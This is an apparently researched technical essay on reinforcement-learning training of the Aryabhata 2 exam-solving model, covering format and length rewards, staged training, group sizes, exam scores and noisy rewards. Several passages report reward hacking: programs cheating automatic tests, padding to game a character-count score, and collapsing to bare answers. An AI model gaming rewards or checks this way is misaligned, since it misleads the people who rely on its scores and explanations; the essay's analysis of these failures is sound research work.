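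*FrameThinker* (2025) reports a similar failure in a model that answers questions about long videos. The model could take actions to examine the video before answering, but a malformed action resulted in zero reward. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to answer without taking any actions, since even a random guess safely earned the format reward. The researchers removed the format reward, but malformed actions were still penalized because they ended the attempt before it could earn any accuracy reward.

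*Right in the Right Way* (2026) directly compares adding the two scores with multiplying them, although its second score measures how closely a program resembles human work, not its layout. The choice made little difference for bug fixing but mattered a lot on a number puzzle where the model could easily cheat the automatic tests. Cheating programs still earned the points for passing the tests when the scores were added, but when they were multiplied, a low resemblance score brought the whole reward close to zero.

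Multiplying the two scores therefore means that a zero on either one makes the whole reward zero, which is harmful if one of the scores is unreliable. In Aryabhata 2, a sound solution to a hard problem gets no reward if its final segment has 99 characters. A team that cares only about correctness would consider that a false negative, but a tutoring company may reasonably consider the answer a failure.

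### What a length score invites

Rastogi and colleagues do not publish a test of the finished model's explanations or a full run without the format reward, so readers can only infer the reward's side effects from its formula.

The length score probably encourages padding. The program counts characters, so restating the question helps as much as justifying a step. Going from 240 to 250 characters raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. LaTeX also helps, because `\dfrac{3}{4}` has 12 characters and `3/4` has three. The explanation doesn't have to be correct, since the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer.

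The ratio also rewards shorter reasoning. The response with 4,800 characters of reasoning and 1,200 in the final segment can reach full marks if the policy either adds about 860 characters to the explanation or cuts 2,000 characters of reasoning. The policy can probably spare that reasoning on an easy question, but the same habit could lead to wrong answers on hard ones. Aryabhata 2 writes much shorter responses than GPT-OSS-20B, which is consistent with cutting reasoning, but the 4,000-token limit also encourages short responses because training reinforces only rollouts that finish within it. The policy could also move some of its working past the marker, where the program would count it as explanation.

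The ratio score also reduces the influence of problems that need long reasoning. Suppose the only correct rollout in a group of eight has 10,000 characters of reasoning and a 1,000-character final segment. Its ratio is 0.09 and its reward is 0.30, so its advantage is +0.27 instead of +0.875. A single correct rollout on a problem with a short solution would have more than three times the effect.

Experiments with other length rewards show that such problems can be serious. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that rose in proportion to response length in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were cut off at the length limit. They then designed a reward that peaks at half the maximum length and falls after that. Truncation became rare, but in one example the model still kept repeating the same paragraph. Aryabhata 2's score should cause less of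 this, because its length part stops rising at 500 characters and its ratio part favours long explanations only when the reasoning is long too.

If the reward ignores length, a model can learn to give only the answer. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers inside a box or answer tags. In one heavily trained run, responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to the nine needed for the tagged answer, while the reward stayed high. Responses to new problems kept their normal length, so the model had not lost the ability to write out a solution. Under Aryabhata 2's formula, a nine-token response would get no reward.

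### Training on format alone

Xin and colleagues also tested how far a model can get if the reward ignores correctness altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 whenever the answer box contained a valid mathematical expression. An empty box or `x +* 2` earned 0, but any well-formed number earned 1, right or wrong. For comparison, they trained the same model with a correctness reward and with a combination of format and length:

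| Reward | Average on AIME, MATH-500 and AMC | MATH-500, 64 samples per problem | Valid format in those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.6% | 61.7% | 87.3% |
| Correct answer | 53.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% |
| Format only | 51.6% | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Format and length | 56.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

For about 15 steps, the format reward worked as well as the correctness reward, and those steps produced about 85% of the total gain. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved.

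The last two columns suggest why. Accuracy among responses in a valid format was 71% before training, 73% after format training and 78% after correctness training. These percentages are not in the paper, and they assume that only responses in a valid format were counted as right. The format reward mainly increased the number of answers the scorer could read, while the correctness reward also made those answers more accurate.

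The baseline also makes the gains look larger. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on MATH-500 and found that the untrained model scored much higher without the usual chat template around the question. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to that level. Xin and colleagues used a template in all their tests, so part of the rise from 36.6% probably just made up for the template's effect.

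Training with the combined format and length reward produced higher scores than training with the correctness reward, but this is weak evidence that answer keys are unnecessary. There was only one run on each of two training sets, and with the first set the difference on AIME was two problems out of 30. Xin and colleagues add that the method should work only if the base model is already strong. Theirs was, since the untrained model solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, about the same as every trained version.

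Format training can make a weaker model less accurate. A small open experiment from 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school word problems, with a reward for putting an answer between the right tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by whether the last number in the response was right, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, when it fell to 0.060 and compliance reached 0.968. The reward didn't check the arithmetic, and leaving out the working may have been an easy way to fill the tags reliably. This was a single run evaluated on only 50 problems, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample.

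The same experiment also tested a loose accuracy reward, which did not require the tags, and a weighted sum of accuracy (0.7) and format (0.3). The loose reward raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 but reduced format compliance from 0.390 to 0.062. The weighted sum raised accuracy to 0.325 and format compliance to 0.838. Adding the scores is therefore not always harmful, at least when the model can already earn some of the accuracy reward.

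Format training doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on responses it generated during training, keeping only those with a valid format. This gave 71.3% accuracy, with 95.0% of responses in a valid format, close to the results of the format reward. Fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions gave only 51.3% accuracy, below the untrained model, so the gain depended on using the model's own solutions.

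### Better answers or more readable ones

If the scorer can't extract many of the untrained model's answers, a higher score from learning the expected format looks like better reasoning. To separate the two, researchers score the same responses twice, once with a strict parser that accepts answers only in the prescribed place and once with a lenient parser that also accepts them elsewhere.

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) scored four models with a strict and a lenient answer reader, before and after 100 training steps. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The strict reader accepted only an answer that came after a marker of four hash signs. The lenient reader looked there first and, if it found no answer, took the last number in the response.

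| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Gain from readability | Gain in lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 59.7 points | 4.6 points |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 26.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 14.1 points | −0.2 points |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 15.8 points | 4.1 points |

The smallest Qwen model's strict score rose almost sevenfold, but nearly all of that gain came from writing answers in a form the checker could read. Rewording the prompt, without any training, raised the model's starting score from 11.1% to 54.4%. The lenient score can also be wrong, because the last number in a response may not be the model's final answer.

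Longer training can add real improvement after the format has settled. Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model briefly on GSM8K, which raised its strict accuracy on that benchmark by 23 points and its lenient accuracy by five. They then continued training from the end of a short run for 2,000 steps. Compared with the untrained model, the share of responses with a valid wrapper rose from 10.8% to 98.3% and lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Similar measurements in their paper have error ranges of about eight points either way, so the size of the gain in lenient accuracy is uncertain. They also tracked the model's internal features and found that about 86% of the total strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps, mostly in features linked to layout, such as paragraph breaks and answer delimiters.

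*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also points to gains beyond format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to box its answers about equally often with a format reward and with a correctness reward, but accuracy was 7.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 5.8 points higher on average with the correctness reward. On some tests, accuracy kept rising after the use of boxes had levelled off.

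Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable to this confusion. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a model that answered a school science question correctly both before and after training on mathematics. Before training, it ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and afterward it put B in a box. On 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only the box. It was 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which accepted answers stated in either form, and 1.0 point with a third, which also picked up letters elsewhere in the text.

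Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. When language models rather than an extractor read the responses, the figure was 77%. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models it was 2%, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. On free-form mathematics, the smaller models boxed about 96% of their readable answers both before and after training, and the format gain was close to zero. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the starting model's answer format differs from the one the extractor recognizes.

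*Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports the same dependence in training rewards. Models prepared in different ways received the same five hours of reinforcement learning. The reward rose mainly for models that started low, such as an unprepared base model that went from 0.002 to 0.131. It stayed flat or fell for models that already answered in the expected format, including the top three.

Scoring can also understate a trained model's accuracy. Verma describes a model that looked broken after training because its reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached the answer box, so the scoring program picked a number from the unfinished working. After Verma turned off the separate reasoning, raised the limit and read only the box, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, a difference within the noise for 200 problems.

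Training on one layout can make a model worse at following requests for another. Before training, Chang and colleagues' larger Qwen model put its answer after the hash signs in 95.45% of responses when asked to. They then trained it to put its answers in boxes, in five runs with different random seeds. In four runs, compliance with the request for hash signs fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the noncompliant responses used a box instead. In the fifth, compliance rose by 2.5 percentage points. A tutoring service that changed its answer format after training could run into the same problem.

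Aryabhata 2's published scores probably include little of this format gain. The evaluation used a model judge as a fallback, so GPT-OSS-20B probably lost few marks for layout. But Rastogi and colleagues report no scores from the end of the first phase, so nobody outside the team knows how much those 300 steps changed the model's accuracy or its explanations.

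## How is prolonged training staged, and what does it add?

After the 300 steps of format alignment, Rastogi and colleagues trained Aryabhata 2 in two further phases. The second phase was by far the longest. The third was short, but it used the hardest questions, and the model attempted each one many more times.

| | Format alignment | Prolonged training | Broadened training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 300 | about 5,000 | about 700 |
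| Successes in four test attempts | 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Questions | about 5,000 | about 80,000 | about 15,000 |
| Rollouts per question | 8 | 8, rising to 16 | 64, rising to 128 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128, rising to 256 | 512, rising to 1,024 |
| Questions per step, if the batch counts rollouts | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The batch size is almost certainly the number of rollouts, though the paper doesn't define it. If so, the second phase covers 5,000 × 16 = 80,000 questions, which is the number listed. If the batch size were the number of questions, the third phase alone would need between 23 and 92 million rollouts, which is implausible for a team with two processors.

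The figures for the third phase are harder to reconcile, because 700 × 8 gives only 5,600 questions, about a third of the 15,000 listed. The team may have drawn the 5,600 from a pool of 15,000.

The second phase generated between 640,000 and 1.28 million rollouts and the third between 358,000 and 717,000, depending on when the settings changed. If each phase spent half its steps at each setting, training took about 1.5 million rollouts in total, and the third phase accounted for 35% of them but only 6% of the questions. The policy saw most questions about once, so it had little chance to memorise answers.

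### When to move on to harder questions

During the second phase, the team raised the difficulty of the question mix once the accuracy reward had stayed above 0.7 for about 20 consecutive steps.

A threshold of 0.7 replaces questions before they lose most of their effect. For a question that the policy solves with probability p, the average size of Aryabhata 2's advantages is about 2p(1 − p) in a large group. That is 0.50 when p is 0.5, 0.42 when p is 0.7 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. However, an average reward of 0.7 can hide differences between questions. The policy might solve every question 70% of the time, or it might always solve 70% of the questions and never solve the rest, in which case no group has any effect.

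Waiting for 20 steps guards against a lucky batch, since each step contains only 16 questions and its average fluctuates. If the policy's true average were exactly 0.7, about half of all steps would exceed the threshold, and 20 in a row would exceed it about once in a million tries. Even if 90% of steps exceeded it, the chance that all 20 steps in a given run would is only 12%. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore keep the policy on the same questions well after its true average had reached 0.7.

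The difficulty labels are rough. A question the model solves 30% of the time still has a 24% chance of four failures, so the challenging category includes some moderately hard questions as well as those with wrong keys. The labels also date from before training and become less accurate as the policy improves. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report on general-purpose reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead updated the difficulty during training. After each pass through their mathematics problems, they removed those the policy had solved every time or not at all. They then put back a random 10% of the hard ones, which the policy might since have learned to solve, and 1% of the easy ones, which it might have forgotten.

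### Fitting the training onto two processors

Updating all 21 billion parameters of GPT-OSS-20B would take far more memory than two H100s have. Rastogi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only the two thin matrices, A and B. Their width is the rank r, set to 64 here, and α, set to 128, controls the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million entries, A and B have 512,000 entries in total. The team reports training 31.9 million parameters, or 0.15% of the model's total. They applied the corrections to the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. In early experiments, including the embedding layer clearly helped the model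 learn.

The team omitted the KL penalty because of a memory limit. LoRA also could, in principle, avoid that limit, because switching off its corrections recovers the reference model. Nemotron-Cascade was also trained without the penalty, so omitting it is not unusual.

When the reward stopped improving, the team merged several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) into one, using an exponential moving average that counts older checkpoints less. With three checkpoints and a decay of one half, for example, they would count for 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the average, from newest to oldest. Each training step moves the parameters partly in a useful direction and partly at random, depending on which rollouts happened to succeed. Averaging cancels some of the random part. The paper doesn't give the decay or the number of checkpoints.

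Rollouts that reached the limit of 4,000 tokens had no effect on the update. Giving them a reward of 0 would have discouraged long reasoning, even when the policy was on its way to the right answer. Wang and colleagues used both treatments in turn. They started with a limit of 24,000 tokens, which 30% to 50% of responses initially exceeded. They ignored those responses because penalising them caused a sharp drop in performance. At 32,000 tokens, far fewer responses exceeded the limit, and those that did received a reward of 0 to control length. They then raised the limit to 40,000, and accuracy on the hardest competition problems rose from 30% to 40%.

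Aryabhata 2's token limit never rose, although GPT-OSS-20B averaged 5,293 tokens per question on the team's evaluation exams. Many of its early rollouts on hard questions must have run past 4,000 tokens. Ignoring these long rollouts avoids penalizing them directly, but the model can never earn a reward on a question that needs 6,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Thousands of steps

The second phase follows ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning, which a team at NVIDIA introduced in 2025. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the recipe in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote out long reasoning, and trained it on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

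The main obstacle for Liu, Diao and colleagues was entropy collapse. As training makes successful responses more likely, the policy's choices can narrow until all the rollouts in a group are nearly the same. The rollouts then tend to earn the same reward, so the advantages disappear. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, only delayed the collapse. They also used asymmetric clipping and a small KL penalty.

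As the policy moved further from the reference model, the penalty increasingly dominated training and the useful updates shrank. The team therefore replaced the reference model from time to time with a copy of the current policy, which reset the distance between them to zero. They also restarted the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past updates.

Training took eight successive runs, and the team changed the settings in response to what went wrong. At the end of the first run, validation scores became unstable and fell, and a reset restored progress. After the team added instruction-following tasks in the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers without stopping. In the next runs, the team penalised responses that failed to end properly. Later it raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32. In the last run, it went back to 16 rollouts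 and doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens.

*Scaling Up RL* reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Much of the logic puzzle gain comes from better formatting, because the original model put its puzzle answers in boxes when the prompt asked for tags.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version that ran for more than 3,000 steps. It replaces the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if validation scores stall, but keeps the optimiser's averages. It also penalises length only part of the time, for example in 100 of every 600 updates, so that the model doesn't settle into a fixed length.

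Aryabhata 2 trained for 5,000 steps and ProRL v2 for 3,000, but Aryabhata 2's steps were much smaller. NVIDIA researchers later continued the ProRL v2 run for 225 steps, which took 4.4 million rollouts, nearly three times the estimated total for Aryabhata 2. Whether progress continues or stalls after 3,000 ProRL steps is therefore weak evidence of what to expect at step 3,000 of Aryabhata 2.

A long run also needs a measure of progress other than the training reward. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Rastogi and colleagues tested their model every 50 steps on questions held back from training and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

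### More rollouts per question

A policy can learn from a hard question only if at least one rollout succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of k rollouts contains at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 8 rollouts | 16 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | 99.9% | 100% |
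| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% | 40% |

If the policy solves a question once in a hundred attempts, going from 8 to 128 rollouts raises the chance of a usable group from 8% to 72%. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, even 128 rollouts will usually all fail.

A larger group doesn't find more right answers for the same amount of computing. At a success rate of 1%, 128 rollouts split evenly across 16 questions would produce at least one right answer on an average of 1.2 questions, compared with 0.7 if all 128 were spent on one question. Large groups therefore make most sense when suitable questions are scarce. They don't seem to have been scarce for Aryabhata 2, if its third phase used only about 5,600 of 15,000 questions.

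*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives another justification for the method behind the third phase. It uses a simplified model of one training step to split the change in the total probability of right answers into three parts. Raising the probability of right answers in the sample always increases this total, and so does lowering the probability of wrong ones. The third part comes from answers outside the sample, whose probabilities also shift because all probabilities must add up to 1. If the sample is mostly right, raising its answers' probabilities takes probability from all other answers, including right ones that weren't sampled, so training with small groups of sampled answers can make the policy lose some of its solutions. Larger groups reduce this effect because fewer likely answers remain outside them.

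Liu, Lu and colleagues tested the idea on the ProRL v2 model, whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps. They continued its training with either 16 or 512 rollouts per problem:

| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
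| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher in slightly less time. Across more than 10,000 test problems, the difference was only 0.33 points, though it was too consistent to be chance. Some of the difference may come from other settings, because the runs with 512 rollouts also had fewer problems per step and a higher learning rate.

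Part of the benefit came from the hardware, which generated responses nearly twice as fast when many were for the same problem (72.4 per second, up from 36.5). The share of responses in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, the only groups useful for training, rose from 41% to 62%. Liu, Lu and colleagues tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so their experiment doesn't show what to expect from Aryabhata 2's group sizes of 64 to 128.

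Rastogi and colleagues varied the group size by question when training the first Aryabhata. They started with eight rollouts and doubled the number up to three times when the group's average reward was low. This uses extra computing only on questions where smaller groups do poorly, whereas the later model's third phase uses a large group for every question.

### One subject at a time or all together

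Aryabhata 2 trained on physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning together. Nemotron-Cascade trained on one domain at a time, starting with human preferences, then instruction following, mathematics, programming contests and software repair. Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for separating the domains. Rules check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but running a batch of generated programs took about seven minutes even after the team had sped it up, so mixed training would delay the mathematics. Separate stages also let the team choose a length limit and learning rate for each domain.

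The danger is that a later stage undoes an earlier one. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to this than training on written examples, because the policy generates its own training text and keeps using old skills that still earn rewards. Their scores for an 8-billion-parameter model mostly support them:

| After training on | Human preferences (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFBench) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench v6) |
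|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 70.0 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Preferences and instructions | 88.0 | 40.5 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 40.4 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Programming contests | 87.8 | 38.1 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 40.8 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

The mathematics score rose 6.7 points during the mathematics stage, then fell 1.8 points over the last two stages. No comparison run mixed all the domains, so the table shows that forgetting was limited but not that separate stages work better than mixed training.

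The successor model moved partly towards mixing domains within a stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single order of stages suits every model. They moved instruction-following training to the start because it harmed the model's performance on human preferences, while later preference training hardly affected instruction following. They also combined multiple-choice science questions, software tool use and structured output in one stage. These domains had similar response lengths and checking times, and mixing them did not lower any benchmark score. Some skills still declined between stages, so the team added a stage in which the model learns from its best earlier checkpoint for each kind of task.

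By those criteria, exam subjects are good candidates for mixed training. Aryabhata 2's subjects share a checker, a response format and a length limit, and their rewards don't conflict. Rastogi and colleagues chose mixed training partly to prevent forgetting, since no subject is absent from the training data for long.

### New solutions or better odds

Training makes right answers more frequent, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up when both get hundreds of attempts.

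*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ordinary RLVR often improved results on single attempts, but when given many attempts, the trained models solved no more problems than the originals, and sometimes fewer. One reason is that training has nothing to reinforce on a problem with no successful rollout. The 2026 paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this limit. Verma, working with one or a few processors, is more sceptical and titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

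In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined where the improvement comes from. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

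The original model could therefore carry out most of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions for it. Those decisions were not simply the ones it was already most likely to make, because accuracy on these problems did not consistently improve when Zhang and colleagues made it concentrate on its own most probable responses. The model also lost some variety in training. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems, while the combination of the two models solved 67.5%. The trained model came from step 460, so the experiment didn't test the effect of thousands of further steps.

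*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by improving small steps until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, and it would probably have solved the problem within a million attempts before training, but a student who asks once is much more likely to get a correct answer after it. The dispute is therefore partly about how many failed attempts should count as being unable to solve a problem.

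NVIDIA reports that ProRL v2 improved pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy, and that it solved tasks the original model always failed. This would be the strongest evidence for new ability, but formatting may explain some of it. *Scaling Up RL* started from the same model, which lost marks even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles because it misplaced the answer box. A model that makes the same formatting mistake every time would fail every attempt, even on problems it can solve.

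Aryabhata 2's results can't settle the question, because Rastogi and colleagues report only the average of four attempts per question.

### Aryabhata 2's exam results

The evaluation used only questions that make sense without a diagram:

| Exam | Questions | GPT-OSS-20B | Aryabhata 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEE Main 2025 | 1,254 | 79.27% | 87.80% |
| JEE Main 2026, January | 557 | 92.46% | 92.99% |
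| NEET 2025 | 150 | 81.33% | 84.66% |
| JEE Advanced 2025 | 63 | 77.38% | 86.51% |
| All questions | 2,024 | 83.00% | 88.95% |

Aryabhata 2 also used 52% to 64% fewer tokens, depending on the exam. Its average token count fell from 5,293 to 2,102, which matters to a company that answers millions of students' questions.

The last row weights each exam by its number of questions, so JEE Main 2025 dominates it and accounts for 89% of the overall gain. On JEE Main 2026 the gain is only half a point, or about three questions. The scores by subject show the same contrast:

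| JEE Main | 2025: GPT-OSS-20B | 2025: Aryabhata 2 | 2026: GPT-OSS-20B | 2026: Aryabhata 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.54% | 95.21% | 96.54% | 96.42% |
| Physics | 73.27% | 84.25% | 92.31% | 93.93% |
| Chemistry | 68.54% | 82.04% | 87.43% | 87.71% |

Chemistry, which the team oversampled, improved by 13.5 points on the 2025 exam but by only 0.3 on the 2026 exam. GPT-OSS-20B had less room to improve in 2026, but that can't fully explain the difference, because three open models of similar or larger size scored between 94.8% and 97.3% that year. Aryabhata 2 had beaten all three on the 2025 exam. The 2025 questions may depend more on conventions that the model learned from PhysicsWallah's question banks. Leaked questions would produce the same pattern, although the team used only training data from before mid-2024 and removed overlaps with the tests.

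The NEET gain is also odd. The model answered five more questions correctly, all in biology, which was not in the training data. Its physics and chemistry scores did not change. A gain this small could be chance, or the model may have become better at finishing and presenting answers in any subject.

On tests outside the Indian exams, the average rose from 84.95% to 87.64%. The score on AIME, an American math competition, stayed at 86.67%, while the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 70.51% to 74.86%.

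On the four exams combined, Aryabhata 2 scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS-120B (88.28%) and Qwen3-30B (88.55%) and slightly lower than GPT-5 Mini (89.71%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (90.23%). All these models date from 2025, and Aryabhata 2 has not been compared with 2026 models on these exams.

Rastogi and colleagues report neither scores after each phase nor runs that skip a phase, so the improvement could come mainly from the 5,000 steps of prolonged training, from the large groups, or from learning to finish within 4,000 tokens. The exam scores also come from a more lenient checker than the one used in training, because only the evaluation had a model judge as a fallback.

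## What happens when right answers are rejected or rewards are flipped at random?

During training, Aryabhata 2 received no reward for a right answer in a form that its checking rules could not recognise. The effect of such a rejection depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose three of eight rollouts on the ellipse question reach 3/4. With a faultless checker and the original GRPO formula, each of the three gets an advantage of +1.29. If the checker rejects one of them, the group's average reward drops from 0.375 to 0.25. The rejected rollout's advantage falls to −0.58, the same as that of the five wrong ones, while the other two right rollouts rise to +1.73. The update still favours right answers overall, but less strongly, because the advantages of the three right rollouts add up to 2.89 instead of 3.87.

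If only one of eight rollouts is right and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. Rejections are therefore especially harmful on hard questions. When the policy has a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt, a group of eight contains at least one right answer 57% of the time. If the checker rejects a fifth of right answers at random, the group contains at least one accepted right answer only 49% of the time.

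### How much of the signal survives

The average effect of random errors follows from two numbers. Let ρ⁻ be the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and ρ⁺ the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If the policy is right in a share s of its attempts, the average reward is ρ⁺ + Js. Subtracting this from the two averages gives the mean advantage of each kind of answer in a large group, without division by the standard deviation:

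$$\text{right: } J(1-s) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -Js$$

If the checker makes no errors, J is 1 and the advantages are 1 − s for right answers and −s for wrong ones. Random errors multiply both by J. For example, a checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.75. On the ellipse question, where s is 3/8, the average advantage shrinks from 0.625 to 0.47 for a right answer and from −0.375 to −0.28 for a wrong one. Training still moves in the right direction, but it needs about a third more steps to make the same progress.

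Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict how a training run ends. As in models of natural selection, each solution to a question gains or loses probability according to its advantage. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, training has no systematic direction, and below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, random errors should change only the speed of learning, so training with a checker whose J is 0.5 should take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training with an error-free one.

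They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
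| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted direction in all three cases. Runs with a lower J were still behind when they ended, so the results don't show that noisy runs eventually catch up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, with false positives doing more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to a theoretical result about the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite, because under it errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. Division by the standard deviation explains the difference better. For a question that the policy solves 13% of the time, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers falls to about 33% of its normal size with the false negatives and to about 27% with the false positives. This calculation assumes groups of eight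 and is not in their paper. False positives also put random rewards into groups where every answer is wrong, which cause useless updates. With false negatives alone, such groups have no effect.

A KL penalty changes the prediction because its pull towards the original model stays constant while errors weaken the reward. With the penalty, training can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most exp(1/β), and random errors lower that limit to exp(J/β). On the ellipse question, with β = 1 and J = 0.75, the highest share of right answers that training can reach drops from 62% to 56%, and more steps cannot recover the difference. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO with a penalty, the equilibrium also depends on J. Aryabhata 2 had no KL penalty, so this limit did not apply to it.

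### Flipping rewards on purpose

Other researchers have tested random errors by flipping the reward between 0 and 1 with a set probability p. Both error rates are then p, so J is 1 − 2p. When p is 40%, J is 0.2. When p is 50%, J is 0 and the reward contains no information.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and randomly flipped the rewards for some of them. Each flip reversed the rewards of all four rollouts on a question. The model's MATH-500 score rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Training collapsed when rewards were flipped on 50% of questions.

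A second experiment makes this tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", while penalizing repetition. The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer. The model could evidently solve most of these problems already, and almost any reward that encouraged it to reason would have led it to do so. Rewarding correct answers without any flips raised the peak by only 5.6 points. With 40% of rewards flipped, the gain was 1.8 points, about a third as much, and even that fraction is uncertain because 1.8 points is only nine problems.

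Llama-3.1-8B fared worse than Qwen. Lv and colleagues report that it learned less even from clean rewards and tolerated flips poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, twice the value at which Qwen still learned, so J alone does not predict whether a run will succeed. The training algorithm may have contributed. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of the group average. A weaker model more often gets all four answers to a question wrong. If the flip then turns their rewards into 1, PPO reinforces all four, whereas GRPO would ignore the group.

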